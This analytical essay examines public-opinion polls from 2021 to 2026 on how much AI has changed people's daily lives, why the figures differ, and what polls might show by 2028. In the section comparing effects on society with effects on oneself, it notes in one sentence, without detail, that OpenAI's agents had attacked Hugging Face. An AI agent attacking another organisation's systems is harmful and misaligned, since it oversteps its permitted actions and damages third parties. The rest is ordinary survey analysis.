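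China's figures are much higher than America's, and the sample may explain part of the difference. Ipsos warns in *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022) that its online samples in mainland China and several other countries tend to be more urban, educated or affluent than the population. In Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023), people with high incomes were more likely than those with low incomes to say AI had profoundly changed their daily lives (54% compared with 45%).

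But a nine-point difference between rich and poor can't explain a gap of nearly 50 points between two countries. The 2023 results also don't fit this explanation well. Ipsos listed Ireland among the countries with unusually urban or educated samples, yet only 31% of respondents there reported a profound change, the joint lowest share of the 31 countries. South Korea, which wasn't on the list, had the highest share, 73%.

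A national tendency to agree with pollsters' statements doesn't explain South Korea's results either. South Koreans were less likely than average to agree that AI made them nervous (44%, compared with 52%) or that companies using it would protect their personal data (40%, compared with 50%).

Some of the difference between countries may therefore be real, because people in some countries may use more AI or recognise it more quickly. In 2023, 68% of South Koreans said they knew which products and services use AI, compared with 35% of Americans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a University of Melbourne survey in which more than 80% of employees in China and India said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. However, that survey was also online, and the same report notes that in data on whole populations,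 AI use instead rises with a country's income per person. So China's 85% is poor evidence of how many people in a random sample of the country would say AI has changed their lives.

### Why the figures for today differ so much

For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 US adults by telephone in March 2026 and asked how much AI currently affects their day-to-day lives. The answers were "a lot" for 21%, "some" for 29%, "only a little" for 30% and "not at all" for 17%.

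This figure and those from the Elon University, Ipsos and Fox News polls all come from American surveys in the first half of 2026, and the lowest of the four is a third of the highest.

| Poll | What people said about AI now | Strongest answer | Two strongest answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | It is useful in their day-to-day lives | 12% | 47% |
| Elon University | It already heavily influences their routine | 18% | – |
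| Quinnipiac | It affects their day-to-day lives | 21% | 50% |
| Ipsos | It has profoundly changed their daily lives | – | 36% |

The polls' results are much closer when only the strongest answers are compared, which range from 12% to 21%. Ipsos's 36% looks high beside these because it combines people who agree strongly that AI has profoundly changed their lives with people who agree somewhat. Someone who "somewhat agrees" may mean that AI has changed their life a bit, which is closer to Quinnipiac's "some" than to its "a lot".

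Readers of the headlines can easily miss how strong the word "profoundly" is. Ipsos replaced it with "significantly" in the summary of its 2023 report, a word that could also describe a modest change, such as a better spam filter.

The published answers to Elon University's poll did not include an option for AI having a moderate influence today. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a week and expects to use it more would have had to choose between a heavy influence now, which is too strong, and a heavy influence within five years, which is at least a reasonable guess. If many people reasoned this way, the poll showed less influence now and more within five years than it would have with a milder option.

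Influence and change are also different. A 20-year-old who has used ChatGPT since school might say that it heavily influences her routine but hasn't changed it, because she can't remember having an adult routine without it. An illustrator who lost his clients to image generators in 2024 and now works in a shop might say that AI profoundly changed his life but has no influence on his days now.

Then there is the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. If a share $a$ of respondents always agree, and a share $t$ of the others agree because the statement is true of them, the pollster will find that

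$$a + (1-a)t$$

of people agree. To get from a true 18% to Ipsos's 36%, 22% of Americans would have to agree automatically, which seems too many. If 10% did, the true figures behind Ipsos's 36% and 53% would be about 29% and 48%. The gap between present and future would then be 19 points instead of 17. Automatic agreement could therefore explain part of why Ipsos finds more change than Elon University, but it can't explain why people expect more change than they have seen.

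Answer options can shift results just as much in questions about whether AI is good or bad. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys. When Pew asked whether people were more excited or more concerned, 37% chose a middle answer and only 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac gave people with mixed feelings no middle answer when it asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good. The questions differ in other ways too, so the middle answer may not explain the whole gap.

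Roser left out all surveys of internet volunteers. In one such poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed. Ipsos's global survey also uses online samples that are not random, and a 17-point error would be as large as the gap between its two American figures. But careless respondents would probably answer both statements the same way, so the gap is more trustworthy than either figure.

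Fox News and Quinnipiac both used random samples, so volunteering can't explain their low figures. Their figures may still be biased, because most of Fox's respondents and all of Quinnipiac's spoke to an interviewer, and some people may be reluctant to tell a stranger how much they rely on a chatbot.

### How the public's earlier forecasts turned out

In the Ipsos survey of May and June 2023, 34% of Americans said AI had already changed their lives, and 57% expected it to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years. In March 2026, 36% said it had done so in the past three to five years. The share who said AI had changed their lives rose by two points, while the 2023 forecast implied a rise of at least 23.

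Even that two-point rise could be chance. If Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 Americans each time, and the samples had been random, the margin of error on the change would be about four points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of two points to a rise of six.

It is a little early to grade the 2023 forecast. Ipsos asked again in March 2026, about two months before the three-year mark at the end of May, and five years will not be up until June 2028. The test is also too lenient in one respect, because "the past three to five years" began between March 2021 and March 2023, before anyone had made the forecast. Some of the 36% may have been thinking of something that happened in 2022. Ipsos also questioned different people each time, so we can't tell whether those who expected a change were the ones who experienced one.

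Other rich countries had made similar forecasts in 2023.

| Country | AI had changed daily life | AI would within 3–5 years | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 57% | 23 points |
| Great Britain | 34% | 58% | 24 points |
| Germany | 33% | 56% | 23 points |
| France | 32% | 51% | 19 points |
| Japan | 36% | 65% | 29 points |
| South Korea | 73% | 82% | 9 points |

The last column is a minimum, because it assumes that everyone who had already felt a change expected another. Japan's forecast would be the hardest of the six to meet, since the share of people there reporting a profound change would have to nearly double by mid-2028. South Korea could meet its forecast with a small increase because so many people there had already reported a profound change.

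In India, almost as many people report a change from AI (63%) as expect one (65%). But Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* explains that interviewers there mostly spoke to people face to face, while respondents everywhere else answered online. People may find it harder to disagree with a statement when an interviewer is in the room.

The international averages go back further, and the oldest forecast has almost run out of time. Stanford HAI gives the averages up to 2025.

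| Survey | AI has changed daily life | AI will within 3–5 years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| May–June 2023 | 49% | 66% | 17 points |
| 2024 | 50% | 66% | 16 points |
| March–April 2025 | 53% | 67% | 14 points |
| March 2026 | 54% | 66% | 12 points |

Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022) reported the first of these results for the World Economic Forum, based on responses from 19,504 adults in 28 countries. Sixty percent expected a profound change by the end of 2026 at the latest. By March 2026, the share who said it had happened had risen from 49% to 54%, five of the eleven points needed to reach 60%.

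The set of countries also changed from one survey to the next, which can change the average even if nobody's opinion does. Mainland China, for example, was in the 2021 survey but not the 2023 one. Ipsos put the rise in expectations between those two surveys at seven points, while the published averages differ by six. This may only be rounding, but it is a reason not to read much into a one-point difference in the table.

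Over the whole period, the share of people who say AI has changed their lives rose by five points, and the share who expect it to rose by six. Both rises are small, given that ChatGPT came out during that time. But the gap between the two has narrowed every year since 2023, because more people say AI has changed their lives while expectations have not changed. If the gap keeps narrowing by about two points a year, it will close in the early 2030s.

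In the US, the gap between expected and reported change narrowed from 23 points in 2023 to 17 in 2026. Four of the six points came from people expecting less change, and the other two came from people reporting more.

The gap is older than the Ipsos series. In 2017, the chip designer ARM and Northstar Research Partners surveyed 3,938 people online, all of whom had some understanding of AI. The Drum's *Global consumers reaching a better understanding of artificial intelligence* reports that 36% thought AI was already having a notable impact on their daily lives, and 71% predicted a far more noticeable one in five years. It also reports that 100% expected a far greater impact by 2027, but surveys almost never find unanimous agreement. The figures would make more sense as running totals, with 36% saying AI already had an impact, another 35% expecting one within five years and the last 29% expecting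 one by 2027.

In ARM's 2017 survey, 71% expected a noticeable change by about 2022. At the end of 2021, Ipsos found that only 49% of people reported a profound change. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because "profound" is a higher bar than "noticeable", and ARM's respondents, who all knew something about AI, would probably have reported more change than Ipsos's. We therefore can't tell how far the 2017 forecast missed. But the ARM survey does show that, long before chatbots could write an essay, people expected AI to affect their lives within about five years.

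"AI" also meant different things in these surveys. In 2017, people associated it with Siri and Netflix recommendations, though a quarter of the Siri users in ARM's survey didn't know that Siri was AI. By 2026, most people probably thought of chatbots first. Someone who counted a voice assistant as a notable impact in 2017 may hardly think of it as AI now.

The public has therefore kept giving much the same answer while the deadline moved from 2022 to 2031. This makes the 66% from 2026 weak evidence that AI will change most people's lives within five years. It isn't evidence against such a change either, because people who predict it every year will eventually be right if it happens.

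Younger people are much more likely than older people to say that AI has changed their lives, but only somewhat more likely to expect it to. In 2023, 58% of Generation Z said AI had changed their lives and 69% expected it to, a gap of 11 points. Among baby boomers, 34% said it had and 59% expected it to, a gap of 25 points. Many older respondents may have expected to soon live the way they imagined younger people already did.

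Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question about AI in their lives in April 2025 and March 2026, and the answers barely changed. Over those eleven months, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and to analyse data from 17% to 27%. In the March poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said more slowly. Yet its effect on their lives fell well short of what most Americans had forecast in 2023.

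People also don't seem to have got their expectations for the next five years from the heads of AI companies. Members of the public have forecast what AI will be able to do alongside the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. According to Stanford HAI, the public expected slower progress in 71% of the cases where the two groups disagreed.

### Effects on society and effects on oneself

Fox News found that the share of voters who thought AI would change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years rose from 43% in 2023 to 53% in 2026. Over the same period, the share of Americans who told Ipsos that AI would profoundly change their own daily lives fell from 57% to 53%. The two polls differ too much to compare their levels, but the opposite trends suggest that people answer differently about society than about themselves.

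Quinnipiac's polls show this more clearly, because the same people answered both kinds of question.

| Group, March 2026 | AI will probably reduce the number of jobs | Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| All adults (left) and all workers (right) | 70% | 30% |
| White-collar workers | 71% | 32% |
| Blue-collar workers | 73% | 22% |
| Born 1997–2008 | 81% | 26% |

Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out. She may be right, particularly about the youngest group, but the two answers don't contradict each other. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the 70% would be right about the job market, and nine workers in ten would be right not to worry. The questions also measure different things, since a worker about to retire could be sure that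 AI will take over his job and not mind.

Workers' answers about themselves also seem fairly sensible. Blue-collar workers were as likely as white-collar workers to expect fewer jobs, but they worried less about their own. In the same poll, 18% of blue-collar workers used AI at work, compared with 49% of white-collar workers. Forecasters like Musk also expect AI to do non-physical work first.

People are increasingly worried about AI's effect on jobs, both in general and their own. In April 2025, 56% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 21% of workers were concerned about their own. Less than a year later, those figures had risen to 70% and 30%. Workers' concern about their own jobs grew faster proportionally.

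People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than on health care, but less so than about its effect on education. In March, 55% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, up from 44% a year earlier. The figure was 64% for education and 45% for health care, where 43% expected more good than harm. Just 21% said AI affected their lives a lot, so at least a third of adults expected it to do them more harm than good but did not say it already affected them a lot.

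*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second Quinnipiac University Poll under that title, put the figure at 53% by late September. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace. These events don't appear to have changed what Americans expected in their own lives. Yet 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser infers from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is probably right, but they may not expect it to happen, since people can reasonably be concerned about a disaster they consider unlikely. When respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

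Concern also depends on whether the pollster mentions AI first. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI. But hardly any Americans name technology when asked to come up with the country's biggest problem themselves, as the AI Digest's forecasters learned.

The Elon University poll has the most striking contrast between how people say AI affects them and how they expect it to affect others. Among LLM users, 42% said that using AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% said it had made it worse. But 55% of all adults weren't confident that other people would keep the ability to think critically, and only 15% were. Likewise, 69% of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, while 18% of users said it had improved their social skills and 9% said it had harmed them. Some of the difference arises because the answers about personal effects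 come only from users, while the forecasts also come from people who avoid AI, perhaps because they distrust it. Users may also be poor judges of their own thinking. Half of them admitted to feeling lazy or taking easy shortcuts at least some of the time when they used a chatbot.

People's forecasts about their own jobs will be easier to check than their forecasts about a profound change in daily life, because people know whether they still have the job. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 11% of workers thought it very likely that AI would replace their current job within five years, and about a quarter thought it somewhat likely. The answers were almost identical in 2024. The five-year period ends in 2029 for the 2024 survey and in 2030 for the 2025 survey.

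## Why growing capability can leave daily life feeling unchanged

At least five steps separate a developer training a capable AI model from a person saying that AI affects her life. The developer has to turn the model into a product she can get. She has to start using it, and then use it often and for something demanding. That use has to change something she cares about, such as her pay or her free time. Finally, she has to notice the change and credit AI for it.

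If 70% of people got past each of the five steps, only 17% would reach the end ($0.7^5 \approx 0.17$). The real shares differ from step to step, so it is a coincidence that this result is close to the 18% of Americans who told Elon University that AI heavily influences their routine. People can also skip steps, since someone can lose a client to AI without ever using it.

### Who uses AI, and which AI they use

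Developers keep some of their best models to themselves for months, as Anthropic was doing in autumn 2026.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, based on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. The growth was probably larger, because the 2024 question asked whether people had *ever* used a chatbot, which is easier to say yes to. Use ranged from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those 65 and over, and from 41% of people with lower incomes to 66% of those with higher incomes.

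Pew Research Center (2026) asked the other half why they don't use chatbots. Sixty percent said a major reason was that they weren't interested, 54% were concerned about their personal information, and 29% didn't know how to use one. About one in five thought they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. If all of those people started and no current users stopped, about 60% of adults would be using chatbots.

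*Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (Edison Research at SSRS, 2026) puts weekly chatbot use at 52% in February, three points higher than the share who told Pew that month that they use chatbots at all. The two figures can't both be right, though sampling error might explain part of the difference. By May, Edison's figure had risen to 65%, the same as Elon University's.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from people counting different things as use. In early March, Epoch AI and Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 adults, about half of whom had used an AI service in the past week. Of those who had used Google's Gemini, 47% had seen an AI summary above their search results, and 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read such summaries and 10% weren't sure, so at least 11% of adults read AI answers without using a chatbot.

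Americans are also unusual in how few of them have used chatbots. In a survey that Google commissioned from Ipsos, 40% of Americans had used one by 2025, compared with 74% of people in emerging markets (*From experimental to essential*, 2026). Higher use fits with the larger changes to daily life that people in many of those countries report, though online samples may exaggerate both.

Most Americans who use ChatGPT weekly have the free version. In the March poll, 31% of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, but only 7% had a paid subscription, including those whose employer or school paid, and another 6% weren't sure whether they had one. Some users also get a weaker model at times. Of all AI users, 18% said that an AI service switched them to a less capable or slower version at least once or twice a month, and 25% didn't know whether this happened.

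Few people use Claude, although Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the Remote Labor Index. In three surveys in March and April, Epoch AI found that 3% to 4.4% of adults had used Claude in the past week. Rainie and Anderson report 9% for May.

Using a weaker model matters more for some tasks than for others. A free chatbot can suggest a dinner about as well as the best model can. But forecasters like Amodei are describing systems that work alone for hours or days, and only 9% of the AI users in the March poll had ever used an AI system that completed tasks autonomously. That casts doubt on the Elon University poll's suggestion that one in five users had built an agent by May.

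### Mostly quick tasks

In the March poll, 62% of AI users said that on the day they used AI most, they gave it only one or two quick tasks. Just 6% of users, or about 3% of all adults, used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily throughout the day.

Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. The rise is far too large for sampling error to explain, but the level is uncertain, because 24% of adults told Pew in February that they use a chatbot daily. Epoch asked people how many days they had used AI in the last week, while Pew asked how often they use a chatbot, and people may report more use when describing their habits than when counting days.

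Other Ipsos data seem to contradict the rise, but both findings could be correct. *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* reports that the share of people familiar with AI tools who use them "often or sometimes" has hardly changed since November 2025, when it was just under 60%. But someone who goes from using AI twice a week to using it every day may answer "often or sometimes" both times. The group of people familiar with AI tools may also have grown, and newcomers probably use them less. Growth can also pause. NORC found that daily personal use rose between April and November 2025, but not after August.

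Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a monthly poll that began in October with 2,015 adults. The poll will show whether the rise continues, but its results can't simply be added to the old series because the top answer is now "5 or more days" a week.

Workers often count as AI users even if they use it very rarely. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports that Gallup found 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, including people who use it only a few times a year. Gallup found that 30% used it frequently and 15% daily. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites another study involving Gallup, in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly.

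AI adoption looks lower when measured by the share of firms than by the share of workers. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. But 47% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had adopted AI. The figures probably differ because a share of firms counts a café with four staff as much as a bank with 100,000, and large organisations employ a lot of people.

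Young people know AI best but often have jobs in which they use it less than older workers do. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 21% of Generation Z workers in Quinnipiac's March poll used AI at work, compared with 39% of Generation X. Many of the younger workers presumably have jobs in shops and restaurants, though such jobs don't rule out using AI. The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed* describes a 70-year-old in the electrical department of a Florida hardware store who asks an AI assistant about products roughly once an hour and thinks his job would suffer without it.

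People who use AI for some things may never think of using it for others. Three weeks before the midterms, 8% of adults were using chatbots to find information about the elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Of those, 40%, or about 3% of all adults, had asked for suggestions on how to vote. Nearly everyone else who uses chatbots could have asked one to compare candidates, but they got their information elsewhere or did without.

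### Faster work with similar results

Even frequent, demanding use may not change much that people care about. In Pew's February survey, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots help their productivity, but only 21% said "a lot", which is about 10% of all adults. 74% of users said chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness, and 72% said the same about their relationships. So a person can get through her email faster every day and still say her life is much the same.

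A large gain in one part of a job can produce a much smaller gain in the finished product, as has happened in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise correspondingly, MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Software users therefore saw much less change than programmers did.

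This is what one would expect if coding is only part of the work. If AI makes a share $s$ of a job $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

An increase of 180% means $k = 2.8$. If coding takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, total output rises by 30%, as it did in the study. Even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. However, more coding activity isn't quite the same as faster coding, and some of the new code may have had little value.

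Other studies of programmers fit this. Waiting for code review also held back output at the firms that Chen and Stratton studied. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. They produced much more code at first, but this gain soon faded, while the code remained more complex than before.

Checking AI's work takes up some of the time it saves. In a survey of 1,149 developers by the software company Sonar, only 4% fully trusted AI-generated code to work correctly, according to Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*. Outside programming, two-thirds of the LLM users in the Elon University poll said they check AI's answers against other sources.

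Most people also still do the same work. In the March poll, 20% of employed AI users said AI now does parts of their job that they used to do themselves, while 74% said it doesn't. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) covers only those who use AI for work at least as much as for personal tasks. Of these, 27% said AI had taken over some of their tasks, and 21% said they had started doing new ones because of it.

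Large companies report a similar pattern. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Agents may take more than a year to pay off. Profit is also a poor measure of AI's benefits. If every firm in an industry cuts costs, competition may push down prices. Customers would then gain without the firms becoming more profitable, and few customers would know that AI was the reason.

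### Changes people don't credit to AI

The gap Gallup found in 2025 between the AI products people thought they used and those they actually used is not new. In 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University found that about five in six Americans used a product with AI, "whether they know it or not", as Gallup's Frank Newport put it in an article carried by the New Straits Times. The most common was a navigation app, which 84% used.

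Gallup counted as AI any technology that can perform a task as humans do. With a definition that broad, it isn't surprising that people didn't think of their navigation apps as AI, and telling them might not have changed their answer about how AI affects their lives. Most of these products are also old, so overlooking them doesn't explain why people notice so little of what AI has become able to do since 2023.

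Pew has asked Americans since 2022 how often they think they interact with AI. The share answering several times a day or more rose from 28% in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, to 36% in February 2026. That is a small rise given that chatbot use grew from almost nobody to half the population over the same period. But until 2026, Pew began by describing AI as something that learns to do things like recognise speech or pictures, which may have prompted people to count more of what they used.

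In the 2026 survey, 51% of adults thought they interacted with AI at least once a day, about twice the share who used a chatbot daily. Many people therefore notice AI outside chatbots, such as in search engines and phones.

The next table puts the American figures for early 2026 together. The last two are calculated from the answers of AI users.

| What US adults said | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
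| They read AI summaries in search results | February | 60% |
| They use a chatbot | February | 49% |
| They use a chatbot daily | February | 24% |
| Chatbots help their productivity a lot | February | About 10% |
| They used AI a lot on their busiest day that week | March | About 3% |

In May, 18% of adults reported that AI heavily influenced their routine. That is high compared with these figures: it exceeds the share who say chatbots help their productivity a lot and is several times the share who used AI intensively. Light use and modest results are enough to explain the 18%, although unrecognised AI may still matter for some people.

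### Decades, as with electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Researchers can improve a model in months, but somebody then has to build useful products around it, and people and organisations have to change how they work. In areas where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine, regulators and professionals also have good reasons to wait for evidence.

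They draw on the economic historian Paul David, who described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how slowly electricity changed American factories. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of factories' mechanical power, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Electricity took about two more decades to reach half of factory power, and the big productivity gains came in the 1920s.

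Buying an electric motor didn't help a factory much on its own. Each factory had run on one steam engine that turned long shafts, with belts carrying power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in a new single-storey building. Most owners didn't want to abandon a factory that still worked, so they waited until it wore out.

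An office that gives its staff a chatbot may be like the factory with the large motor. Suppose an insurance company's AI drafts a reply to a claim in a minute, but the draft waits three days for a manager to approve it. The customer gets her money about as late as before. To pay her sooner, the company would have to decide which claims don't need a manager's approval and persuade its lawyers to agree.

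Critics object that AI needs far less construction than electricity did. Anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, and according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), LLMs have spread faster than almost any other technology in history.

A study found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The March 2026 poll supports their point, because most users still did only one or two quick tasks with AI on their busiest day.

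The rise in near-daily use is harder for them to explain. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from supplying less than 5% of factory power to supplying half, while near-daily AI use more than doubled in five months. They could fairly reply that using AI every day is easier than reorganising an insurance company. But the evidence that people mostly use AI for quick tasks dates from before the rise, and people who use it every day may have started giving it more to do.

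AI may also help with the reorganisation itself, which is probably its biggest difference from the motor. An AI agent could study how claims move through the company and write the software for a new procedure. The company's managers would still have to accept the result, and its lawyers would want to know who is responsible when the software wrongly refuses a claim.

### Why the change might feel sudden

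Others think AI's effects are already growing quickly and that the public will notice them late and all at once. The five steps show how that could happen. If the share of people who get past each step rises from 70% to 80%, the share who get past all five nearly doubles, from 17% to 33%. At 90% per step, it is 59%. Moderate improvements in products, habits and workplaces could therefore greatly change what people tell pollsters, if the improvements come at about the same time.

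Supporters of this view point to AI companies' revenue, which grew faster in 2025 than even enthusiasts had expected. Customers were presumably getting something for their money, but a small number of them can account for a lot of revenue. Adding up the subscriptions in the March poll suggests that only around 15% of adults paid for one themselves, or fewer if some paid for several. Businesses can also multiply their spending on AI without most of the public noticing.

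Their other main evidence is an August 2026 finding by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone, so an effect like this could grow for years before most workers felt it.

The title of their update begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the affected group is small. If 2% of all workers were that young and in such jobs, a 19% gap would amount to about 0.4% of the workforce, too small a share to change a national poll. Some of the gap may also have causes other than AI. A manager of programmers who writes Tech Trenches notes that hiring in technology was falling before AI models became good.

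The evidence from layoffs is even less certain. Tech Trenches, citing the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, reports that US employers attributed 121,401 announced job cuts to AI between January and October 2026, about one in five. Announced cuts for all reasons were 44% lower than in the same months of 2025. In October, employers attributed only 1,265 cuts to AI, the lowest monthly total of the year. AI could still have destroyed jobs while the rest of the economy improved, but these figures don't fit a wave of mass unemployment. Employers also choose which reason to announce, and AI may sound better to investors than overhiring. Some workers may therefore blame AI for a job loss it didn't cause, just as other people don't realize that it lowered a price.

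The weakest point in this view is its prediction that people should already have begun to report a larger effect on their lives. In Quinnipiac's polls, the reported effect barely changed between April 2025 and March 2026, even as people used AI more. But most of the jump in near-daily use came after that, so it may not have affected people's answers yet.

### What polls could show by 2028

Neither side has published a forecast of poll results, but their arguments imply different ones. The thresholds in the table are rough.

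| Measure in the US | Latest figure | If change takes decades | If perception catches up suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI affects day-to-day life "a lot" (Quinnipiac) | 21% | Below 30% | Above 40% |
| AI has profoundly changed daily life (Ipsos) | 36% | Below 45% | 57% or more |
| Employed AI users for whom AI does parts of their old job | 20% | Below 30% | Above 40% |
| Adults using AI at least six days a week | 19% | Any level | Well above 19% |

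The 57% is what Americans forecast in 2023 for mid-2028 at the latest. If the pace since then continues, the figure will be about 37% or 38% by that date. The last row does little to show which view is right, because Narayanan and Kapoor could be right even if everyone used a chatbot every day. The best evidence for their view would be if most adults used AI nearly every day by 2028 but the first three figures had hardly changed.

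A high figure wouldn't necessarily mean that people used AI more or that it had improved their lives. If employers blamed AI for layoffs in a recession, many more people would say it had changed their lives. A low figure could also mislead, since people who have used AI for years may stop thinking of it as a change. Pollsters can reduce both problems by asking, as the March poll did, about specific things such as whether AI now does part of a person's job.

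Results in 2028 would also test the two views unequally. If the figures rose above the thresholds in the last column, it would be hard to argue that such changes take decades. Low figures would count against people who expect a sudden shift only if those people name a date now, because otherwise they could say the shift was still coming.
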